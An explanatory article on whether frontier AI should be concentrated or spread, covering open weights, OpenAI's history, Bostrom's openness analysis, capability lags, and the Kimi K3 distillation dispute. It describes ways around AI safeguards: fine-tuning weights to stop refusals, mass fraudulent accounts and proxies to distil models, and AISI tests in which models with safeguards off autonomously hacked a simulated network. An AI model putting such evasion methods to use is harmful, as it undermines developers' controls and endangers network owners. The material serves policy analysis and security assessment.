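# Concentrated control or wide spread of frontier AI, and the dilemma of the leading developer

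## What does it mean to concentrate frontier AI or to let it spread?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Few organisations can build one, because training takes enormous computing power and a great deal of money. Those that can may keep their models and methods to themselves or share them. Concentration means that one or a few actors control the most capable models or the means of improving them. Proliferation is the spread of a capability to more actors, whether the developer releases it or others imitate it, steal it or develop it independently. People who work on AI have disagreed about which is safer since the mid-2010s.

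The question is most pressing for the leading developer. Suppose a company is about to train a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software. Each of its options shifts the risk without removing it. If it publishes the model, every defender and every criminal can use it, and the company cannot recall the copies. If it shares the model only with selected partners, everyone else has to rely on its choice of partners. If it withholds the model, criminals can't use it, but one private company has a way to break into other people's computers. If it stops work before training the model, a rival a few months behind may build the same thing and handle it worse.

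### Weights, services and the steps between

A modern AI model is a neural network, in effect a very long calculation whose result depends on billions or trillions of numbers. Training sets those numbers, called weights or parameters. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model or train it further to change its behavior, for instance so that it stops refusing dangerous requests.

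The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on machines it owns or rents. Users send requests through an app or an API (an interface that lets other programs use the model) and get answers back. The developer can read the requests, refuse some of them, set the price and end the service. It gives up all of this control when it publishes the weights, because anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machine without the developer's consent. In *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI counts a release as open-weight when the developer makes the model's core parameters public. The training data and methods may stay secret, and often do.

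A developer has many options between full secrecy and full release. It can use a model only inside the company, lend it to outside testers, or practise staged access, giving selected users such as network defenders the model before the public. It can also sell access while keeping the weights, publish the weights, or publish them with the code, data and methods behind them. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, took several of these steps within two weeks in autumn 2026. On 23 October it began selling access to a new model through an API and promised the weights by 4 November, as Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Before releasing the weights, it measured the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) and reduced that ability. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, found Moonshot's account of this work unusual for a launch announcement,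 and pointed out that nobody outside the company could check its figures until the weights appeared.

In December 2026 the frontier companies are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which are all American and sell closed models. Moonshot is close behind. In late-October results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, cited by Willison, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55, below Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, both at 53. Newer closed models have since moved ahead, and on 3 December Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi 93 days behind the closed frontier.

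### Five things that few or many can hold

People who argue about concentration often have different things in mind. At least five things can be concentrated or widely spread, and each can change without the others.

Computing power is the most physical of them, consisting of chips, data centres and the electricity to run them. A chip busy with one user's work is not available for another's, whereas weights are a file that can be copied by anyone who has it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at two bytes each fill about 5.6 terabytes. Heavy compression brings that down to about 1.4 terabytes, but even then, as 问舟 (2026) reported in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a single machine with consumer graphics cards can hardly run it. So anyone with an internet connection can download the weights, but almost nobody can run them at home. Most people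 who want to use such a model will still rent it from a company with the hardware, though they may now have a choice of companies.

Many people can use a model that one company controls, as ChatGPT shows. OpenAI said around the start of December 2026 that more than 1.2 billion people use the service each week and that over 100 million pay for it, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report. Access is therefore very widely spread, but OpenAI keeps the weights of the models behind the service and decides what they refuse, what they cost and when an old version disappears. Users control the models too, since each directs them to their own ends, and this matters because a billion people with different aims do not act as one. However, they have this control only as long as OpenAI allows it.

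OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, uses the word in its wide sense. In *Our principles* (2026), he writes that in future either a few companies will hold power through superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) or people will hold it in a decentralised way, and he promises to put general AI into as many hands as possible. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* (2026) notes that this choice leaves out the possibility of many competing providers. Under Altman's framing, OpenAI can remain a central supplier and still describe its business as decentralisation.

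Research methods are the algorithms, training recipes and practical know-how used to make a model. They spread through papers, published code and employees who change jobs. A company can publish a model's weights while keeping its methods secret, which lets others use and modify the model but not make its successor. It can also withhold the weights and publish a method that only three or four organisations have the hardware to apply.

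The last thing is the capacity to automate AI research, which means using AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. This takes a sufficiently capable model, knowledge of the methods, and enough computing power to run many copies of the model and test their ideas. This capacity can therefore stay concentrated even when everything above looks dispersed. A developer might sell its model to the whole world and still be the only one able to run a hundred thousand copies to develop the next model, or it might use a stronger, unreleased model internally. Counting users or downloads would not reveal either situation.

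### OpenAI's case for openness, and its retreat

OpenAI tied itself to spreading AI more publicly than any other developer, and its position shifted early. On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Elon Musk, who would co-chair the new organisation, about who should lead AI development. He wrote that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. The message opens the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of correspondence that emerged largely from a later lawsuit between Musk and Altman.

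OpenAI made a broader case in public that December. In *Introducing OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2015), it described itself as a non-profit that did not need to make money for investors, and said that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". It would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. Musk argued in an interview at the time that the best defence against misuse is to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group has a power the rest lack. The wording of the founding post is looser than its reputation suggests. OpenAI did not promise in it to release every model, or say what it would do if a particular system looked dangerous.

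Within a month, the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, proposed to Musk "being less open" as the technology drew nearer, in an email that TheWrap's *After Elon Musk's Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* dates to 2 January 2016. Sutskever took the company's name to promise everyone a share in the benefits, and thought it would be fine to keep the science private. He called sharing everything the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes", a phrase quoted in VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk*. Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published the exchange in *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, after Musk had sued it for abandoning its mission. OpenAI chose which emails to print, and a one-word reply is weak evidence of what Musk had understood, let alone other donors or the public. The email is better evidence about OpenAI itself,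 since its chief scientist was planning to make it less open years before there was a powerful model to withhold.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to become less open. By its own account, its leaders realised in early 2017 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would need billions of dollars a year, mostly for computing power, and that a non-profit could not raise it. In 2019 OpenAI created a subsidiary in which investors could earn up to 100 times their stake, and Microsoft put in an initial $1 billion, as the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (2026) recounts. The *OpenAI Charter* of 2018 defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In it, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing, while sharing safety and policy research would become more important. Outsiders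 have no good way to tell how much the commercial and safety reasons each mattered.

The first well-known test was GPT-2, a language model whose weights OpenAI hesitated to release in 2019 because it was unsure of the social effects. In a later post, Altman calls that worry misplaced but says it led OpenAI to iterative deployment, which means releasing successively stronger systems so that society can adjust to each. GPT-2 did little harm, but that is little evidence of how safe it is to release models that can break into networks. Altman acknowledges in the same post that OpenAI may at times have to trade some of its users' empowerment for resilience against new dangers.

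Musk's lawsuit left open what OpenAI had owed anyone, because a jury in Oakland found in May 2026 that he had filed too late and did not rule on the merits, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*.

### Bostrom on the short run and the long run

OpenAI's founding set off an argument among people worried about advanced AI. Krakovna's *Clopen AI* (2016) described disagreement even within the AI safety community, where many feared concentrating the power to create AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the fullest analysis in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He used "openness" to mean releasing all relevant source code as soon as practicable and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. Openness has several dimensions, each a matter of degree. A developer can be open about its safety techniques, goals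 or capabilities while keeping its code private.

Bostrom found openness mostly good in the short run. Software and ideas are non-rival, meaning one person's use leaves no less for others, so free release puts existing techniques to wider use at little cost. Over a somewhat longer period, openness also affects the incentive to innovate. A firm that cannot profit from its discoveries may invest less in making them, but a discoverer still has a head start while others copy, and ambitious researchers prefer employers who let them publish. Bostrom's best guess was that one developer becoming more open would speed progress, and that faster progress would do net good in the near and medium term.

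Bostrom judges openness differently for the long run, by its effect on two problems. The control problem is how to design very advanced AI so that it does what its designers intend. The political problem is how to ensure that whoever commands such AI uses it for the common good.

Openness affects control mainly by making the race closer. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them are near the front at once. Bostrom imagines a safety measure that takes six months to build and test after the rest of the system works. A developer with a year's lead can add it and stay ahead, but in a close race, one that takes the six months loses the lead to someone less careful. The same problem arises if a safe version runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. The more contenders there are, the more likely it is that one of them will go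 ahead without safeguards. But openness can also help, since outsiders who can examine a system may notice dangers that its builders have rationalized away.

Bostrom accepts much of Musk's point about the political problem, agreeing that closer competition makes it less likely that one developer captures the benefits of advanced AI. The exception is when hardware is already plentiful and only one last idea is missing. Openness then helps small groups, because one of them can win by combining that idea with shared knowledge. Bostrom also doubts that many AI systems would keep one another in check, because developers working from the same code may all build in the same flaw.

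The balance depends partly on whose interests count. For someone who puts people now alive first, speed matters a great deal, since almost one per cent of them die each year and advanced AI might save many. For someone trying to minimise the risk of extinction or permanent ruin, Bostrom thought losing the option to pause mattered more. He calls this reasoning tentative, and it rests on plausible premises rather than measurements. The definition also leaves out model weights, which later became the main subject of dispute. The argument about racing applies only partly to weights. Publishing them gives a finished system to people who could never have trained it, which immediately increases the number of possible misusers, but the effect on the race depends on how much a rival can learn from the weights.

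Bostrom also noted that a project could start open and close later, gaining the early benefits of openness without making the final stage of the race more competitive. Sutskever had proposed something close to this to Musk. But if a developer can revoke openness, nobody is guaranteed a share in what comes later, and that guarantee was one of the main reasons for wanting openness.

### The trade-off

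In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect that AI capable of doing research will compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. They note that some people would consolidate AGI development into a single project to reduce the competitive pressure to cut corners on safety, but that this could increase the risk that a few humans gain extreme power. They use this dilemma as an example of how working on one danger in isolation can worsen another, and they do not estimate the size of either effect.

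Their recommendations apply to different layers. They would distribute data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keep frontier AI available to many parties within and between countries. They would still block access to particular dangerous knowledge, such as how to design a biological weapon. Such restrictions are easier to enforce on a closed service than on weights that anyone can download, so a policy of wide access may depend on a few companies keeping the weights to themselves.

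MacAskill and Moorhouse also see value in "the leading power (like the US and allies)" having a strong lead, because a country well ahead can slow down during the fastest period of change without being overtaken. But the same lead would let it dominate everyone else. They suggest that other countries might accept the lead if the leader credibly promised to share power and benefits afterwards. They argue that the leader should want this bargain too, because a guaranteed 80 per cent of a very large pie is better than an 80 per cent chance of all of it. They concede that making the promise credible would be very hard.

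## How long does a lead in capability last?

A developer's capability lead is the time a rival would need to match what it can do now. The developer can slow down and stay in front only if that lead is longer than the slowdown. A developer that is a year ahead could adopt Bostrom's six-month safety measure and stay in front, but one that is two months ahead could not. In late 2026, the best downloadable models are two to seven months behind the best closed ones on most published measures. The gap in computing power is much wider and is closing more slowly.

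### Cheaper for followers, better for leaders

Reaching a given level of AI performance gets cheaper every year, so capability would spread even if no developer published, leaked or lost anything. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes the fall in cost to better chips and better algorithms. The computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. In image recognition, new algorithms halved the computation needed to reach a given accuracy every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together, these rates would cut the cost of reaching a given level of performance about thirteenfold in two years.

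Actual prices fell about that fast. Training a model to correctly classify 93 per cent of a standard set of photographs cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020. In 2022 the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

In a simple model by Pilz and colleagues, a developer spends i dollars, which buys b = H(i) operations at current hardware prices. Current algorithms turn those operations into a performance of p = A(b), so p = A(H(i)). Because H and A both improve over time, the same i yields a higher p each year. A follower can therefore match last year's performance for less money. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A leader who spends as much as last year gets a better model, which they call the performance effect. They adapted both ideas from 2020 work by Tucker and others on how much data training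 requires.

A leading developer can stay ahead indefinitely and still lose its monopoly on each ability it develops. If an ability requires a certain level of model performance, the biggest spender gets it first, a company with a moderate budget gets it later, and eventually an individual can afford it. By then the biggest spender has newer abilities that nobody else has.

In practice leaders also raise their spending, which widens the gap. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, more than twenty times as much as GPT-3. The gap narrows where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so further improvement is worth little and everyone catches up. Some dangerous abilities may have a similar ceiling, since a model does not have to be the best in the world to help someone make a weapon.

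### How capability reaches other developers

A rival with enough money and chips can work out a technique for itself, especially once the leader has shown that it works. If the leader publishes the technique, the rival doesn't need to. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost no such details about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues thought that by then better methods were spreading mainly through employees who changed companies.

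Senior people leave AI developers, and investors back them. Sutskever left OpenAI and now has a company called Safe Superintelligence, in which Nvidia invested $5 billion in July 2026. Mira Murati and Lilian Weng, also formerly of OpenAI, founded Thinking Machines (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). An employer can forbid departing staff to take documents, but they will still remember which experiments failed.

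Someone who steals a model's weights gets the finished model at once. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. A thief still needs enough chips to run the model and does not necessarily learn how to build the next one. If a developer publishes the weights, everyone gets what a thief would get.

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, requires access only to the stronger model's answers. The follower sends that model a very large number of questions and tasks, records the replies and the reasoning behind them if it can get it, and trains its own model to produce similar text. Its model acquires some of the same skills without the long series of experiments that first produced them. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, as Anthropic acknowledged in *Detecting and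 preventing distillation attacks* (2026). But the follower still needs a capable model to start from and chips to train it, and it can't distil a model it can't query.

Companies that forbid rivals to distil their models have trouble enforcing the ban. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), wrote in a joint cybersecurity advisory that Chinese developers used resellers that hide the user's identity and a grey market of proxies that evade geographic limits. The agencies added that teams shared subscriptions bought in bulk, and that when an American company blocked one path, automated systems switched to another.

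### How far behind are the followers?

To measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones, Raschka takes an open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a common scale for models of different dates, and finds the first publicly available closed model that scored as high. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights, and 93 days before Raschka's count on 3 December 2026. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. So the best open-weight model was about three months behind and the best American one about six. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

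The lag at release has followed no steady trend. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026. In October 2025, Epoch AI reported an average gap of around three months on its own index of general capability. It put the gap at four months for January to May 2026, with a score difference about as large as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

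The gap is larger in cybersecurity. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model on its cyber tests, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the closed frontier. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had earlier tested GLM-5.3's predecessor and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It put them four to seven months behind in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The two evaluations used different tests and models, so the higher figure in October does not mean the gap had started to grow again.

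Some of these estimates probably understate how far the followers are behind. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and puts the gap at roughly four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. A developer can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and get a score that overstates what its model can do.

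Older tests can also miss a gap that newer ones show. The research firm SemiAnalysis scored models on four benchmarks from the same period, with the best result set at 100. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 had nearly caught OpenAI's GPT-4o, scoring 94.1 against 95.5. Yet a month later, DeepSeek's next major model, R1, was 130 days behind on Raschka's measure, because OpenAI had meanwhile released a model much better at long chains of reasoning.

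All of these gaps are measured between public releases, which can hide part of the lead. Suppose a company uses a finished model internally for three months before selling it, and a follower publishes an equal model three months after that. The public gap is three months, but the follower reached that level six months after the leader did. Followers have unreleased models too. Moonshot sold access to K3.1 Pro twelve days before publishing the weights, so its lag behind Fable 5.1 was 52 days by the earlier date. The public gap understates the lead if leaders hold their models back for longer than followers do, and they often have reason to. Forlini reported, for example, that OpenAI worked closely with the US government before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Raschka warns that developers may have reached a given score earlier with private models, and outsiders rarely know how much earlier.

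The leader also cannot infer from a lag measured on past progress how long it could stop before losing its lead. A follower that is three months behind today might need three months to catch a leader that stands still, or much longer if it depends on distilling the leader's next release.

### Was Kimi K3 a copy?

Distillation became a diplomatic dispute after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. Moonshot claimed that the model performed "competitively" with Claude Fable 5, then the most advanced model widely available (Gordon, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*).

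Moonshot itself admitted to "a noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. The article also reported suspicions that Chinese developers tune their models to the benchmarks. Raschka's measure supports Moonshot's admission. Ninety-five days before K3's release was in the spring, before Fable 5 came out on 9 June, so K3 had matched an earlier closed model.

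On 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of building an internal platform to distill American models and using it on Fable. He also said that Moonshot had acquired servers in Thailand with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US export rules keep from Chinese companies (Quartz, 2026). But he called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), and the administration continued to support open-weight models while it considered action against Chinese companies.

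华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* quotes a reply from Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, who said that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. Xia joked that if Kratsios was right, Moonshot deserved a Guinness record for distilling and training a frontier model in 15 days. Xia's date for Fable looks wrong. By Raschka's figures, Fable 5 had been public since 9 June, and the US government effectively forced it off the market later that month, so 1 July was probably the date of its return. The 36 days from 9 June to K3's release are still very little time to build a large model from scratch, but they could be enough to distil answers into an existing model, since developers usually add such material late in training.

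Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to the lack of evidence for the accusation, and some drew attention to K3's technical innovations. Further evidence came in September, when Anthropic said that Moonshot had made over 23 million distillation exchanges with Claude between May and July, a period that includes the last months before K3's launch (金融界, *偷把用户请求转接Claude？*, 2026).

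Anthropic also said that Moonshot had passed off Claude's work as Kimi's. Over ten days, Moonshot allegedly used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to forward nearly 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude, then gave the customers Claude's answers. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) adds that Moonshot allegedly kept at least some of these exchanges for training, and that the company declined to comment. A company that forwards requests is selling another company's ability and loses it when the account closes, whereas distillation permanently changes the company's own model.

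The Chinese government rejected the charges. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to its own technological strength (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and accused Washington of a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). This is a fair point about the technique, but it does not answer the charge that Moonshot used false accounts to break a supplier's terms.

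Moonshot very probably trained on Claude's answers on a large scale. Anthropic gave specific numbers and Moonshot has not disputed them in detail, though Anthropic is a competitor and nobody outside the company can check its logs. The security agencies' advisory may not independently confirm the claim, because Anthropic says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it shares intelligence with the authorities.

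The evidence is much weaker for the narrower claim that K3 owes its level to Fable. Moonshot forwarded the customer requests mostly to Opus, a different Claude model. In the advisory's executive summary, the NSA, CISA and FBI link distillation to particular DeepSeek and Alibaba models but name no Moonshot model. Measuring how much K3 gained from Claude's outputs would require training it again without them and comparing the two versions, which only Moonshot could do. In the October results that Willison cited, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored two points above Fable 5.1, which suggests that Moonshot can do more than imitate.

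### The gap in computing power

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones within the year, but that the United States would keep its advantage in total computing power. Chinese developers have not quite caught up, and the United States has kept its computing advantage.

Nvidia has a large advantage over Huawei in producing AI chips, which need a scarce component called high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together, these estimates imply that Nvidia can produce about 200 times as much computing power. For 2028, Epoch expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much memory and get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which would still give it about a hundredfold advantage. Even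 if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory that year, it would produce only about 11 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

However, Chinese developers can also get computing power from sources other than Huawei. If the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. Developers can also get round the limits through smuggling and foreign data centres, and Moonshot has done so if Kratsios was right about Thailand.

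By a rough calculation, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's computing power would be more than three years behind if the computing power needed for a given result falls thirteenfold every two years. Moonshot is a few months behind, so either it has far more computing power than Huawei's output suggests, or it gains a great deal from distillation, published research and its own ideas. The calculation uses rates from older image models, but no plausible rate would reduce the lag from a hundredfold disadvantage to three months.

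A chip shortage also matters after a model is finished, because serving customers takes computing power. A developer with too few chips can still publish the weights and let companies with more hardware run the model.

### Delay or lasting denial

Developers and governments can delay the spread of a particular ability, but they probably can't prevent it permanently. Keeping weights closed delays it until a rival builds an equally capable model or steals the weights. Keeping methods secret works until someone who knows them leaves or someone else has the same idea. A developer that catches others distilling its model makes imitation slower and more expensive, and one that withholds the model entirely leaves them nothing to copy. None of this stops independent development, which gets cheaper every year. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards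 matched frontier performance within a year.

Under today's leaky restrictions, followers catch up with a leading model roughly two to seven months after its public release on most measures, plus however long the leader kept the model to itself before then. The restrictions account for only part of this delay, because followers would need some time to catch up anyway. Stricter measures against distillation would lengthen the delay by an amount that depends on the unresolved part of the Kimi K3 case.

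Governments can withhold computing power from a rival for longer than software, because nobody can copy a chip the way they copy a file. Export controls limit how many copies of a model the rival can run, how many customers it can serve and how many experiments it can try at once, but they don't keep it below a fixed level of capability for ever. These limits could matter more if AI systems do most of the research. They last only as long as governments maintain them, and a single decision to export a few million chips could undo years of controls. Forlini reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers limits on chip exports and distillation to a ban on open-weight models. Both measures would slow the spread of capability and also hold back Anthropic's competitors.

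A lead of a few months can still be useful. Pilz and colleagues argue that after discovering a dangerous ability, leading developers should use the time before it spreads to warn governments and build defences, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. A shorter gap leaves less time for this, and the fixes protect only users who install them. In October 2026 Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3, which trailed the leading models by six to seven months, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at about $1,000 each. In biology even a much longer delay might not be enough, because a better model may not find a cure for an agent that someone designed with a worse one. For abilities that are this hard to defend against, Pilz and colleagues want governments to watch for early signs and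 prepare ways to restrict the spread before it starts.

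## Why restrict the most capable models to a few developers?

Keeping a frontier model closed delays others by months and rarely stops them for good. Restriction is therefore justified only if the delay, or having fewer holders in the meantime, is worthwhile. Three separate arguments support it: fewer people would have the means to cause mass harm, fewer developers could lose control of a powerful system, and defenders would have time to prepare before attackers get the same tools.

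These arguments support different policies. Someone who worries about misuse can accept a billion users, as long as the developer refuses dangerous requests and nobody steals the weights. The risk of losing control depends on how many developers train and run such systems, including developers that never release them. The argument about time supports only a temporary restriction, and only if defenders get the model first.

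### How risk grows with the number of holders

Suppose that every organisation with a dangerous model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, through malice or by mistake, independently of the others. The chance that n organisations all avoid disaster is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 1 per cent for one organisation, 9.6 per cent for ten and 63 per cent for a hundred.

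The 1 per cent figure is only an illustration, and real holders are not independent. Developers who work from the same code may share a flaw, as Bostrom noted, and so may those who distil the same model. If all ten systems would fail in exactly the same circumstances, the chance of a disaster falls back to 1 per cent, but nobody would then have a sound system to help contain the damage.

Holders also affect one another's risks. If competition among ten developers makes each careless enough to double its risk to 2 per cent, the total risk is 18 per cent. If they instead use their models to repair weaknesses that would allow a disaster, and cut each one's risk to 0.1 per cent, the total falls to 1 per cent, the same as for the single holder at the start. Much of the dispute about openness is over which effect is larger.

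Some holders are also far more dangerous than others. If a hundred careful banks and hospitals each pose a risk of 0.01 per cent, their combined risk is about 1 per cent. Adding one reckless holder with a risk of 10 per cent raises the total to almost 11 per cent. A developer can therefore share a model with many users at little risk if it chooses them well, but it can no longer choose them once it publishes the weights.

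The risk of deliberate harm depends largely on how many people can get a model to help them. If one in ten million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users wanted to kill as many people as possible, that would be 120 people. Most such people lack the skill, but a capable model might supply it. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic takes extra precautions with any model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The policy has a separate threshold for models that could help a well-funded team design a new weapon by replacing a type of specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds in the world.

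### The unilateralist's curse

A disaster can happen even if everyone means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want the common good, where any one of them can take a step that affects everybody. They show that if each person acts on their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best, a problem they call the unilateralist's curse.

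Each developer's estimate of the value of a step, such as publishing a model, contains some error. One favourable estimate is enough for the step to go ahead, so in effect the most optimistic developer decides. Suppose that publishing a certain model would do more harm than good, and that each developer who has it has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding the opposite and publishing it. The chance that someone publishes it is 10 per cent with one developer, 41 per cent with five and 88 per cent with twenty.

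*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares the unilateralist's curse to the winner's curse at auctions, where the winner may well have paid too much because every other bidder thought the item was worth less. A developer can correct for the unilateralist's curse by considering what its competitors have done. If several have an equally capable model and none has published it, their restraint is some evidence that publishing is a bad idea, though they may only be protecting their income. Under the principle of conformity that Bostrom and colleagues recommend, people in this position would discuss publishing before anyone did it, adjust their own estimates in light of the others', or accept the group's decision.

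The reverse problem arises when one objection is enough to block a step, because the most pessimistic person then decides and good ideas fail too often. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting without wider consent is often beneficial, as with whistleblowers. This argument is weaker for model weights, because nobody can recall them once they are published, whereas a developer that waits can still publish later.

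Having fewer developers reduces the unilateralist's curse but doesn't improve anyone's judgement. If there is only one developer, everybody depends on that developer's judgement, and if it wrongly withholds something useful, no rival can supply it.

### A vulnerable world

Bostrom gave a more general reason to worry about widely available technology in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has drawn many balls that did good and some that did both good and harm, but so far no black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks this may be partly luck. Nuclear weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If anyone could have built a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, a tiny minority could have destroyed city after city.

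Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes in important ways. At present, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, or solve the most serious global coordination problems, and some people would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim to have proved it.

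An AI model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen might be a black ball, because it would put rare expertise in a file that anyone could copy. But the hypothesis supports restriction only for abilities that are both extremely destructive and easy to use, and it includes no test for recognising them in advance. If such an ability spread, preventing its use might require watching almost everyone, which would itself be dangerous.

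Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons may be a poor guide to AI. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, those efforts have taken an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. They were at least somewhat enforceable because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. The nearest equivalent for AI is chips, but developers following the leaders need fewer of them every year.

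### Can current models do serious harm?

The best public evidence comes from hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Unlike the institute's earlier test networks, it had no weaknesses planted for models to find. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both of these OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every run they completed. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

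Passing the UK's hardest cyber test did not cost much. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs at a median cost of $168, and the quickest run cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs at a median cost of $429. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network to withstand attacks for much longer. A model had first completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network only in April.

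AISI had switched off the models' safeguards for the test, and no security team was defending the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own* (2026) points out that a setup error also gave the models a head start. The results are therefore better evidence of what someone could do with the weights, or with a way around the safeguards, than of what an ordinary customer can do. They still support the argument about misuse. Almost any attacker could afford $168, so most of the protection has to come from the safeguards and OpenAI's control of the weights.

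OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber capability as "Critical", and AISI said its results support it. OpenAI gives this rating to a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working exploits for them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

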